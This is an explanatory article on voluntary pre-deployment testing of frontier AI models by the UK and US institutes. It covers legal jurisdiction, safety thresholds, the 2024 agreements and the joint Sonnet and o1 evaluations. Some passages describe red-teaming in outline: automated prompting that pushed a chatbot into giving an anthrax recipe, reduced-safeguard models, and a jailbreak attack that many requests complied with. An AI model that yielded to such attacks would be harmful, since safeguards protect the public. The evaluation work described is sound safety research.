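# Pre-deployment testing agreements between AI developers and the US and UK institutes, and whose evaluation counts

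## What the two institutes do, and what it would mean for one of them to have jurisdiction

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it. Since 2024, several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have let two government bodies test new models. One is the AI Security Institute in London. The other is an office of the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements are voluntary. No statute requires a developer to hand over a model or wait for the result, and no law specifies what a developer must do if the two bodies disagree. Still, the practice has lasted long enough to raise the question of whether companies and governments now treat one country's finding on a model as the one that counts.

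### Frontier models, thresholds and safety frameworks

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges by sixteen companies, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. As models improve, one that meets this definition one year usually no longer meets it the next.

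A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it wants extra safeguards or a halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares setting a threshold to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Ability rises gradually, so somebody has to choose the point where the consequences begin. For hacking, that point might be the ability to break into a company's network without human help.

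The Seoul text also allows developers to define thresholds using estimates of risk, the strength of safeguards or the setting in which the model will operate. A model may have a dangerous skill, and so exceed a capability threshold, while its filters keep the remaining risk below a risk threshold. Two testers using different thresholds could then report opposite results for the same model without contradicting each other.

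A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer sets out its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks and, in the extreme case where no safeguard keeps the risk below the threshold, not to deploy the model. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under the pledges, companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their "home governments" where appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. Britain co-announced the pledges, but under their wording it has no special standing towards an American developer and can take part only as one trusted actor or outside evaluator among others.

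### How a test runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year of work, describes its testing procedure. Staff design the tasks, decide how to score them and outline the report before the model arrives, because the release may be close and there will be little time for quality checks later.

The developer then gives the testers access, ideally to both the version of the model that the public will get, with its safeguards in place, and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The institute also asks to be able to switch filters on and off and to train the model further on tasks of its own. A version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed is called a reduced-safeguard model. Testers who meet only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that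 the safeguards block.

The institutes use several kinds of test. Some are sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry, with a second language model grading the answers against a rubric written by experts. Others test the model as an agent, giving it software tools to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to extract harmful help by any route they can think of. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them working on a chatbot that had declined to list the ingredients for anthrax. They sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

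Time limits how much of this the testers can do. The institute sketched three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. A marked jump in ability leads to full red teaming and perhaps uplift studies, which can take several weeks. The institute acknowledged that a light test can miss an ability that a heavier one would have found, in which case nobody runs the heavier one.

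Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Better prompts, extra training and supporting software can all raise a score. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a determined attacker might reach. A finding that a model is above a threshold is therefore usually firmer than a finding that it is below. The first rests on something the testers saw the model do, the second on their failure to make it do so. (Errors in the other direction happen too, for instance when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The institute keeps the two sets apart for that reason.)

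After testing, the testers report to the developer, which decides whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards, restrict access or wait. The report can change what the public gets. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, British testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says none of them remained at release.

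### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023, and it took its current name in February 2025. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the new body was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. They defined an evaluation as an attempt to understand a system, with no pass mark or conditions for deployment. The institute now has about 100 employees, according to The New York Times, though developers do not tell them how the models were trained. Some critics want a more powerful body. MLex's *UK AI model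 testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a call by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

The US government also announced its institute in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It stayed there when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MacKenzie recounts in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It has had its present name, CAISSI, since autumn 2026. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST assigns it voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations,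 with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST also gives it a task with no counterpart in the British founding paper, guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task gives the institute a stake in any argument about whose evaluation should count.

Neither institute can block a release. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, treat the absence of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the earliest institutes, those of Britain, the US and Japan. However, a ministry or a White House office may have powers or leverage that the institutes lack, and may use them because of what the institutes' tests found.

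### Jurisdiction in law and in fact

Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, defines jurisdiction in its broadest sense as a state's lawful power to act, and hence to decide whether and how to act. International lawyers divide it into the powers to prescribe (make rules), adjudicate (establish that someone has broken a rule and what follows), and enforce (impose the consequences). A state with full jurisdiction over frontier models could set a threshold and order developers to submit to testing, rule that a particular model exceeds the threshold, and then stop its release or punish a company that released it anyway.

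A state can prescribe by executive order or administrative rule as well as by statute, according to the American *Restatement (Third)*, an influential summary of the law that Kaczorowska-Ireland quotes in *Jurisdiction*. Either government could therefore have exercised jurisdiction even though neither Congress nor Parliament has passed an act on testing.

Even if both countries legislated, that would not settle which of them prevails. Oxman explains that a state's jurisdiction rests mainly on territory and nationality. An American company working in California falls under US authority on both grounds. Britain could claim jurisdiction based on the use of the model on British soil, or on the effects doctrine, which lets a state act against conduct abroad that causes injury at home. Lawyers dispute how far that doctrine reaches when the effects are economic or arise online. Both states could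 have jurisdiction over the same release, and no general rule ranks their claims. Some lawyers argue that the state where the conduct takes place should come first. Others rely on comity, the practice of holding back out of regard for another state's interests. Merger control works without a ranking. A large merger that affects both American and European markets will probably face scrutiny from both authorities, and either may object. Enforcement is more clearly limited. Britain could not send officials to inspect a model on servers in California without American consent.

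In model testing, a body has de facto jurisdiction if companies and governments treat its finding on a model as decisive although no law gives it that power. The term comes from international law, where it usually describes a state that controls territory or activities without legal title. The standard case is an occupying army. Scholars differ on how far factual control alone can establish jurisdiction. Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, presents jurisdiction as a site of political struggle over who gets power, and notes that writers have extended the concept to private actors. On that view, it makes sense to look for jurisdiction in practice as well as in legal texts. Besson (2012), in *The Extraterritoriality of the European Convention on Human Rights*, resists reducing jurisdiction to factual power or control. For her, it is a relationship between an authority and those subject to it.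 Her subject is human rights, but her warning also applies to model testing. A government that gets its way once through pressure has shown power, but jurisdiction would need something steadier, such as companies that expect to follow its finding and plan their releases accordingly.

De facto jurisdiction is easy to confuse with three weaker positions. An evaluator has access if it can examine the model. It gives advice if the developer hears its findings but remains free to ignore them. It has influence if the developer changes something as a result. The GPT-5 episode is a case of influence, because the testers demonstrated flaws, and a developer has good reason to fix a demonstrated flaw whoever finds it, even a university laboratory. De facto jurisdiction is visible only when a developer thinks the evaluator is wrong, or would prefer to release anyway, but still follows the finding.

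### Five questions to ask of an evaluator

Such disagreements rarely become public, so most of the evidence is indirect. Five questions help to organise it.

1. *Who sees the model first?* An early look gives an evaluator time to ask for changes before anybody else has formed a view. It may also reflect nothing more than scheduling, or which office had staff free that week.
2. *Who sets the threshold?* An evaluator that measures a model against the developer's own threshold is applying the developer's rule. One that substitutes its own threshold has taken over the part of the work that resembles prescribing.
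3. *Whose finding is recorded as the answer?* Developers publish safety documents with new models, and governments keep files of their own. If the evaluators disagree, it matters which result the developer and the two governments write down as the model's status, and which they leave in an appendix or omit.
4. *Does the release depend on it?* The evidence here is a delay, a restriction or a cancelled launch that the developer would not have chosen by itself. A launch that goes ahead after a favourable finding tells an observer very little.
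5. *Can that evaluator keep others from looking?* In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US testing was complete, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, and not from the American institute, so the body that can exclude a rival need not be the one that tests.

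These questions are not equally important. Making the release depend on the evaluator is the closest thing to enforcement, and without that power an evaluator can at most have a strong influence on the decision. Testing first and being able to exclude other evaluators are both forms of control over access, and a government could have both while the company still made the final decision. Control over access also affects whose finding goes on record, because an evaluator that never saw the model has no finding to offer.

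### An invented disagreement

Suppose a Californian company has built a model called Larch. The company's safety framework sets a cyber threshold, which Larch crosses if, working alone, it completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least half of its attempts. The company has promised that if Larch crosses the threshold, it will offer the model only to vetted customers. The company gives both institutes two weeks with Larch under separate agreements, neither of which specifies whose finding takes precedence.

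The British institute tests a version of Larch with reduced safeguards and spends most of its first week building software that helps the model keep track of long tasks. Larch succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, or 60 per cent, which is above the threshold. The American institute tests the version meant for the public, with standard tools, and records 7 successes in 20 attempts, or 35 per cent, which is below the threshold.

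Chance may have played a part. A model that succeeds half the time would score 12 or more out of 20 in about one series in four, and 7 or fewer in about one in eight. Both results, in that order, would happen only about one time in thirty, so the different methods are the likelier cause. Neither institute has made a mistake. The British result shows what Larch can do for someone who has removed its safeguards and worked hard on it, and the American result shows what an ordinary customer would get. The company does not specify in its framework which of these the threshold refers to.

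The company could restrict Larch, release it, run a third test of its own or ask the institutes to repeat the testing together. Its choice would tell an observer little about which institute it defers to. It might restrict the model out of deference to the British institute or out of caution, and it might release the model out of deference to the American institute or because it wants revenue. The observer would also need to see how the company handles a later model that the American institute finds above the threshold and the British institute finds below it.

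| British finding above, American below | American finding above, British below | What the pair of decisions suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Restriction | The American finding decides |
| Restriction | Release | The British finding decides |
| Restriction | Restriction | Either institute can hold up a release, or the company is cautious by habit |
| Release | Release | Neither finding decides |

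Real cases will be less clear than this, because companies seldom publish both institutes' findings and the institutes may test different versions of a model. The table still shows what kind of evidence would distinguish between accounts of the arrangements.

### Three readings of the arrangements

On one reading, the United States decides in practice. The developers at issue are mostly American, the Seoul text gives home governments a role, and, according to Stan, an administration official defended the September request on the grounds that these are American companies. If so, we should see developers wait for American findings before releasing models, and release them over British objections. It would still be unclear whether the American institute decides or another part of the US government does, with or without the institute's work.

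Another possible reading is that the developers still decide and the institutes advise. This fits the founding documents best. Companies write the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them and choose the release date, and both governments describe the testing as voluntary. If a company held back a model it considered safe because a government evaluator had found it unsafe, that would be strong evidence against this reading. Complying with a request about who may test a model is weaker evidence, because a company can give way on access and still control the release.

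The remaining reading is that the two institutes hold different kinds of authority. Others would rely on the British institute's findings because its testers are good and numerous. The New York Times noted that security experts widely cited its results on Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company kept from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability. The American institute's authority would come from being part of the government that can put the most pressure on the companies. Developers might then rebuild their safeguards in response to a British report but set the release date and the list of permitted users according to what American officials want. This reading holds only if the division survives a real conflict. If American officials can cut off British access whenever they choose, the British institute keeps its authority only as long as they allow it.

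## From summit pledges to the August 2024 agreements

Britain gained access to unreleased models before the United States did. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. He got each of them to agree to let a new government task force test their models before release, as TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts. No other government had such a promise at the time. In June, he announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes.

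Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies without settling what it meant in practice. They first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

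The British side still worried that company staff might watch the tests, which ran on company servers, and adjust a model so that it passed. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the British tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. To test whether a model could help somebody work with a dangerous virus, they asked it about a harmless one that required the same skills. According to TIME, officials came away believing that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies, because the institute could do nothing without access to the models.

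### The Bletchley testing pledge

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies held a session on testing. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome as a chair's statement of what the participants acknowledged, not a contract or treaty.

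The participants agreed on the need to rigorously assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for devising and carrying out tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations took place, and planned to invest in the staff and science this would need.

The wording favours the country where a model is developed. Each government's role concerns models "developed within their countries", under local law and in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Governments of countries where a model is deployed remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, and governments planned to share results with those countries when they could do so safely. For an OpenAI model, the United States therefore had the main role, and Britain kept a right to protect British users, which the participants did not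 define. The participants set no deadline for handing over a model and no consequence for failing to do so.

British ministers described the result in stronger terms than the written pledge. A UK government press release presented it as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies, and Sunak announced that developers and governments would work together on testing new models before release. The British institute then worked from the ministers' version, while the companies could cite the written one.

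### Complaints about access in early 2024

By February 2024 the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily. People close to the companies told the newspaper that the tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a release. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* quotes the government's reply that it would share findings as appropriate and would expect developers to act on any risks before launch. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, took a firmer line, saying that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release and that the institute was putting that into practice, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*.

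That spring Politico reported that most of the companies had not let the British institute test their models before deployment. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but "very difficult to implement".

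The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, was more positive. In it, Hogarth wrote that staff had tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but he named neither the model nor the companies. The model may have been Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested it before release, and two of them said the test found no significant new risks. Hogarth's account and Politico's can both be true, because a company can engage in months of talks over terms without handing anything over.

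If the Politico report was right, the only developer that cooperated was DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. That fits the Bletchley wording about models developed at home, but a simpler explanation is that DeepMind's staff and the institute's knew each other and worked in the same city. Either way, Britain could not demand the access it expected, and an American company that skipped the test broke no specific written promise.

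Access improved over the summer. In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the British institute's director and chief technology officer, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November. TIME counted at least three frontier models that the British institute had tested before their public launch.

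### The reports that American law required

The United States had one compulsory measure in this period. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order required developers of major AI systems to share vital information with the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. The administration began implementing this requirement in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

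Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies had to meet that bar. The requirement itself only obliged developers to disclose the results of their own tests. They did not have to let officials examine the model or delay its release while officials read the report. The companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests, but NIST still had to write a common standard, so Commerce could not yet reliably tell whether a good result reflected a safe model or an easy test.

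President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty. The American institute's voluntary agreements remained in place, even though NIST had presented them as building on the same order. In 2026 a spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as ongoing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

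### The memorandum between the two governments

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It fulfilled a commitment that Raimondo had made at Bletchley to set up a formal partnership, as she explained in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. No developer was a party to it. The British government published a summary and not the full text, as the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The two institutes intended to:

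- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the whole range of their work.

Donelan gave MPs a similar description of the plans in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

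The promised joint test was a cautious choice because it involved a publicly accessible model, which the institutes could test without asking a developer for early access. Testing an unreleased model together would depend on the companies.

The promise to share information was also limited, because the institutes would share only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a developer's agreement with one institute restricted who could see the results, the memorandum gave the other institute no way round the restriction. A developer could therefore decide how much of what it showed one institute would reach the other.

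In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, published on the British institute's website, Donelan writes that the two institutes had agreed to "share model access" as well as research insights. The official summary does not mention sharing access. The difference matters a good deal because a right to share access would let one institute bring the other in to test a model, rather than only report its own findings. The phrase may reflect a term of the unpublished text or may be loose drafting. The transfer of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results in June 2024 does not settle the question, since the British institute passed on its findings and not the model.

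The summary also contains no rule for disagreements. Raimondo expected the two countries to stay aligned "to the greatest extent possible" as they developed tests and guidelines. Hogarth wrote that the memorandum had "soldered together" the two institutes, and announced a San Francisco office so that his staff could work closely with the Americans. In spring 2024, neither government seems to have planned for one institute finding a model dangerous when the other did not.

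### The agreements of 29 August 2024

The American institute reached its own access agreements nearly five months later. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, and called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provides for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start".

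Both companies welcomed the deal in general terms. Clark said Anthropic would use the institute's expertise to test its models "before widespread deployment", Dille reported for the news site MeriTalk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was happy to have an agreement for pre-release testing of its future models. He thought it important that this happen "at the national level", and added "US needs to continue to lead!", according to SC Magazine. Neither man said what his company would do if the institute found a serious problem.

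NIST described the two memoranda in the same words, so the table below applies to both companies.

| Term | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The institute will receive access to major new models | Which models count as major, how early access begins, and whether it includes a reduced-safeguard model |
| Access after release | The institute will have it | How long it lasts |
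| Joint research | It will cover evaluation methods and ways to reduce risks | Specific projects, and who controls the results |
| Feedback | The institute plans to suggest possible safety improvements | Whether a company must respond |
| British role in the feedback | The American institute plans to collaborate closely with the British one | Whether the memoranda provide for this, and what British staff may see |
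| Confidentiality | Nothing | Who may read or publish the findings |
| Term | Nothing | How long the agreement runs, and how the parties renew it |
| Exit | Nothing | Whether a party may leave at will, and with how much notice |
| Duty to wait for results | Nothing | Whether testing can delay a release |

Some of these gaps affect how useful the access is. A company could hand over a model the afternoon before its launch and still have given access "prior to" release, but the institute could hardly finish even its automated tests in that time. Clark's phrase about widespread deployment also allows a limited release to selected customers before testing is finished. The public terms do not rule out either course, but the memoranda may contain an unannounced timetable that does.

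Neither the government nor the companies seem to have released the full texts of the 2024 memoranda, and there is no sign that anybody has obtained them through a records request. The nearest attempt is a lawsuit over a later document. In September 2026 Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework that the White House had drawn up that summer for reviewing advanced models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

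### What a memorandum can bind a party to

The August memoranda are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Memoranda usually aren't, but a document's title does not determine whether it is binding. Courts generally look at the wording to decide whether the parties meant to create legal obligations. A single memorandum can contain a loose plan to cooperate in one clause and a strict duty of secrecy in the next. Governments dealing with each other also show whether they mean to be bound through their choice of verbs, and the April summary uses "intend" throughout.

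Without the texts of the August memoranda, their legal effect is a guess. If they follow a common pattern, any binding clauses would protect trade secrets. A court could then enforce the institute's duty of confidentiality to the company, but no obligation of the company to the institute.

If OpenAI had released a major model in 2025 without showing it to the American institute, NIST could not have asked a judge to order a test or award damages, assuming the access clause is not binding. It could have complained in public, stopped cooperating, or asked a more powerful part of the government to pressure the company. OpenAI would also have had to explain why it had departed from a document it had signed, so even a memorandum that no court will enforce makes it harder for a company to back out.

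Britain had less in writing, and its access in 2023 and 2024 rested on the Downing Street conversation, the negotiated phrase about early or priority access, the chair's statement from Bletchley and the working arrangements on logs and classified material. The British institute seems to have announced no memorandum with a developer in those years, although CEPA reports that it has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has continued to describe its work with two of these companies as voluntary, for example in the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

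| | American access from August 2024 | British access in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main basis | A signed memorandum with each company | Spoken promises and a summit statement |
| Companies covered | OpenAI and Anthropic | The three at Downing Street, then the ten at Bletchley |
| Models covered | Major new models from each company | No agreed definition made public |
| Means of enforcement | None known | None |

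The British arrangement covered more companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and others that had signed nothing with the Americans. It was also easier to forget, because the companies had made their promises to Sunak, who lost office in July 2024, and it was unclear whether those promises passed to the next prime minister. A memorandum between a company and an agency, by contrast, stays on file, so a new administration can find it and renegotiate it.

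Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the new Labour government intended to put its institute on a statutory footing, which would set out how developers should work with it and give it the power and independence it needed. The promised legislation would also make it easier to bring in more companies, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that his staff wanted to preserve their relationships with developers, and that this concern was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. Parliament has not passed a testing law, which might have freed them from that concern and given Britain a stronger legal claim to see models than the United States had.

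### Whether the Americans led in 2024

Some evidence suggests that, under the 2024 arrangements, the American institute led and the British one assisted. The Bletchley participants gave each government a role in testing the models developed in its own country, and most of the leading developers were American. The American institute had signed agreements with two of them. NIST mentioned the British institute only as a partner in preparing feedback. In October 2024 the Biden administration asked the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. TIME judged that the American institute might be better placed to take the lead, if necessary by securing access for itself alone.

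Altman's remark about American leadership is weaker evidence than it looks. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) notes that California's legislators were then about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. His call for testing at the national level could easily have meant Washington rather than Sacramento, and nothing in his post concerned London.

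The word "partner" does not show rank either. When Britain launched its institute in November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the United States among the countries that had agreed to partner with the institute. Each government presented its own institute as the one the other was joining. In the April summary, the two have equal standing, with the same intentions and the same limits on what they share.

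The UK institute was ahead of the US institute in testing. It had around ten times the budget, by TIME's estimate, and more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It had tested unreleased models before the US institute had an agreement to see any. In June, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the US institute read the results. An outsider that summer would have had good reason to think the UK institute's evaluations counted more, if only because the US institute had so few of its own.

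The claim of American leadership is therefore accurate for the written agreements but not for the testing itself. It also overstates the American institute's authority. None of the published terms let the institute overrule a British finding, test first, or keep the British out, and none obliged a company to follow either institute's advice. The agreements did give the American institute a direct arrangement with the companies for access to their models, an advantage that would matter more once its own testing improved. As far as NIST's announcement shows, British involvement in the American institute's feedback was only a plan, which a later administration could drop without breaking a published promise.

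## The first joint tests, November and December 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024. Four weeks later, the American and British institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of it. On 18 December they published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, which had come out on 5 December. Both developers received initial findings before launch. The institutes, then abbreviated as US AISI and UK AISI, may have run other joint tests, since UK AISI wrote in November 2024 of "several joint testing exercises" with the US government. The scores in the two reports are now out of date. In 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

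### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two staffs worked together on methods and on what the results meant. For Sonnet, staff first tried the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set and reviewed the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, Sonnet report). With o1, bugs remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, o1 report).

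In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. In the American hacking tests, each attempt could last up to 100 messages.

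The institutes reported many results as Pass@N, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved one American hacking challenge, Delulu, in two of ten attempts. That challenge adds 0.2 of a success to the Pass@1 total but a whole success to the Pass@10 total. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If *p* is one in five, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89 per cent. Pass@10 makes sense for hacking because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

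The institutes gave the same tests to publicly available models to judge whether a score was high. A new model that scores no higher than an existing one probably adds little to what an attacker can already do. For the upgraded Sonnet, the reference models were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test included all three. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet.

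### Who tested what

The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The o1 tests covered all of these except safeguards, possibly because the version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release.

Only the American institute published biology results. It tested the model on 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. For the sequence and cloning questions, the model could also use bioinformatics software, because the human experts who set the comparison scores had tools too. The British institute also assessed biology, but both reports say it was not publishing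 its findings "at this time".

Both institutes tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden flag. The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47, of which 15 were public and 32 were private challenges from its own staff and outside specialists. Private challenges are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. British experts rated the challenges by the skill required. Most were rated at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, or an "apprentice" with one to three years in the profession.

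The British institute also had people help Sonnet with tasks it had failed alone. In one task, the model had to redirect victims to a false address by corrupting the system that looks up website names. It found all the devices on the network and drew up a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out even with an operator's help. A fully automated test would have recorded the failure but not the partial progress.

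To test software and AI development skills, the American institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning model. A score of 0 per cent means no improvement on the starting point, and 100 per cent means matching the best human result. The British institute used 14 groups of tasks, including general reasoning problems, and estimated that the tasks would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours.

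| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet (best reference model) | o1 (best reference model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges, Pass@10 | American | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, non-expert level, Pass@10 | British | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level, Pass@10 | British | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score | American | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
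| Software engineering, success rate | British | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning, success rate | British | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The apprentice-level score for o1 is uncertain. The technical report's summary puts it at 46 per cent, equal to the best reference model, but the report's detailed results put it at 36 per cent, as does NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

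In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it had the software tools. The o1 model matched the experts only on tables, and on cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 trials. The American institute then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The model's scores generally fell, so some of its success on the original questions probably came from eliminating wrong options.

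### Whether the two institutes agreed

The safeguard tests on Sonnet gave the clearest agreement. Both institutes took harmful requests from the same three categories of a public dataset, HarmBench, and both tried an attack the British institute had developed against the earlier Sonnet. In the British test, the upgraded model complied with 77.8 per cent of the requests on an average attempt, and with 97.8 per cent at least once in five attempts. The American institute graded answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98 per cent of answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks for which it gave detailed scores, at least half scored 4 or 5.

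This was close to a replication, though the US institute had borrowed the UK institute's attack. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that ideas of acceptable use differ between countries, "including between the United States and the United Kingdom". The institutes measured how well the model's refusals held up and did not try to settle which requests a model ought to refuse.

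The two institutes' results on Sonnet's hacking ability agreed in substance, and neither suggested a large jump. In the American tests, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. In the British tests, Sonnet scored somewhat higher than the earlier Sonnet, but mostly within the margin of error.

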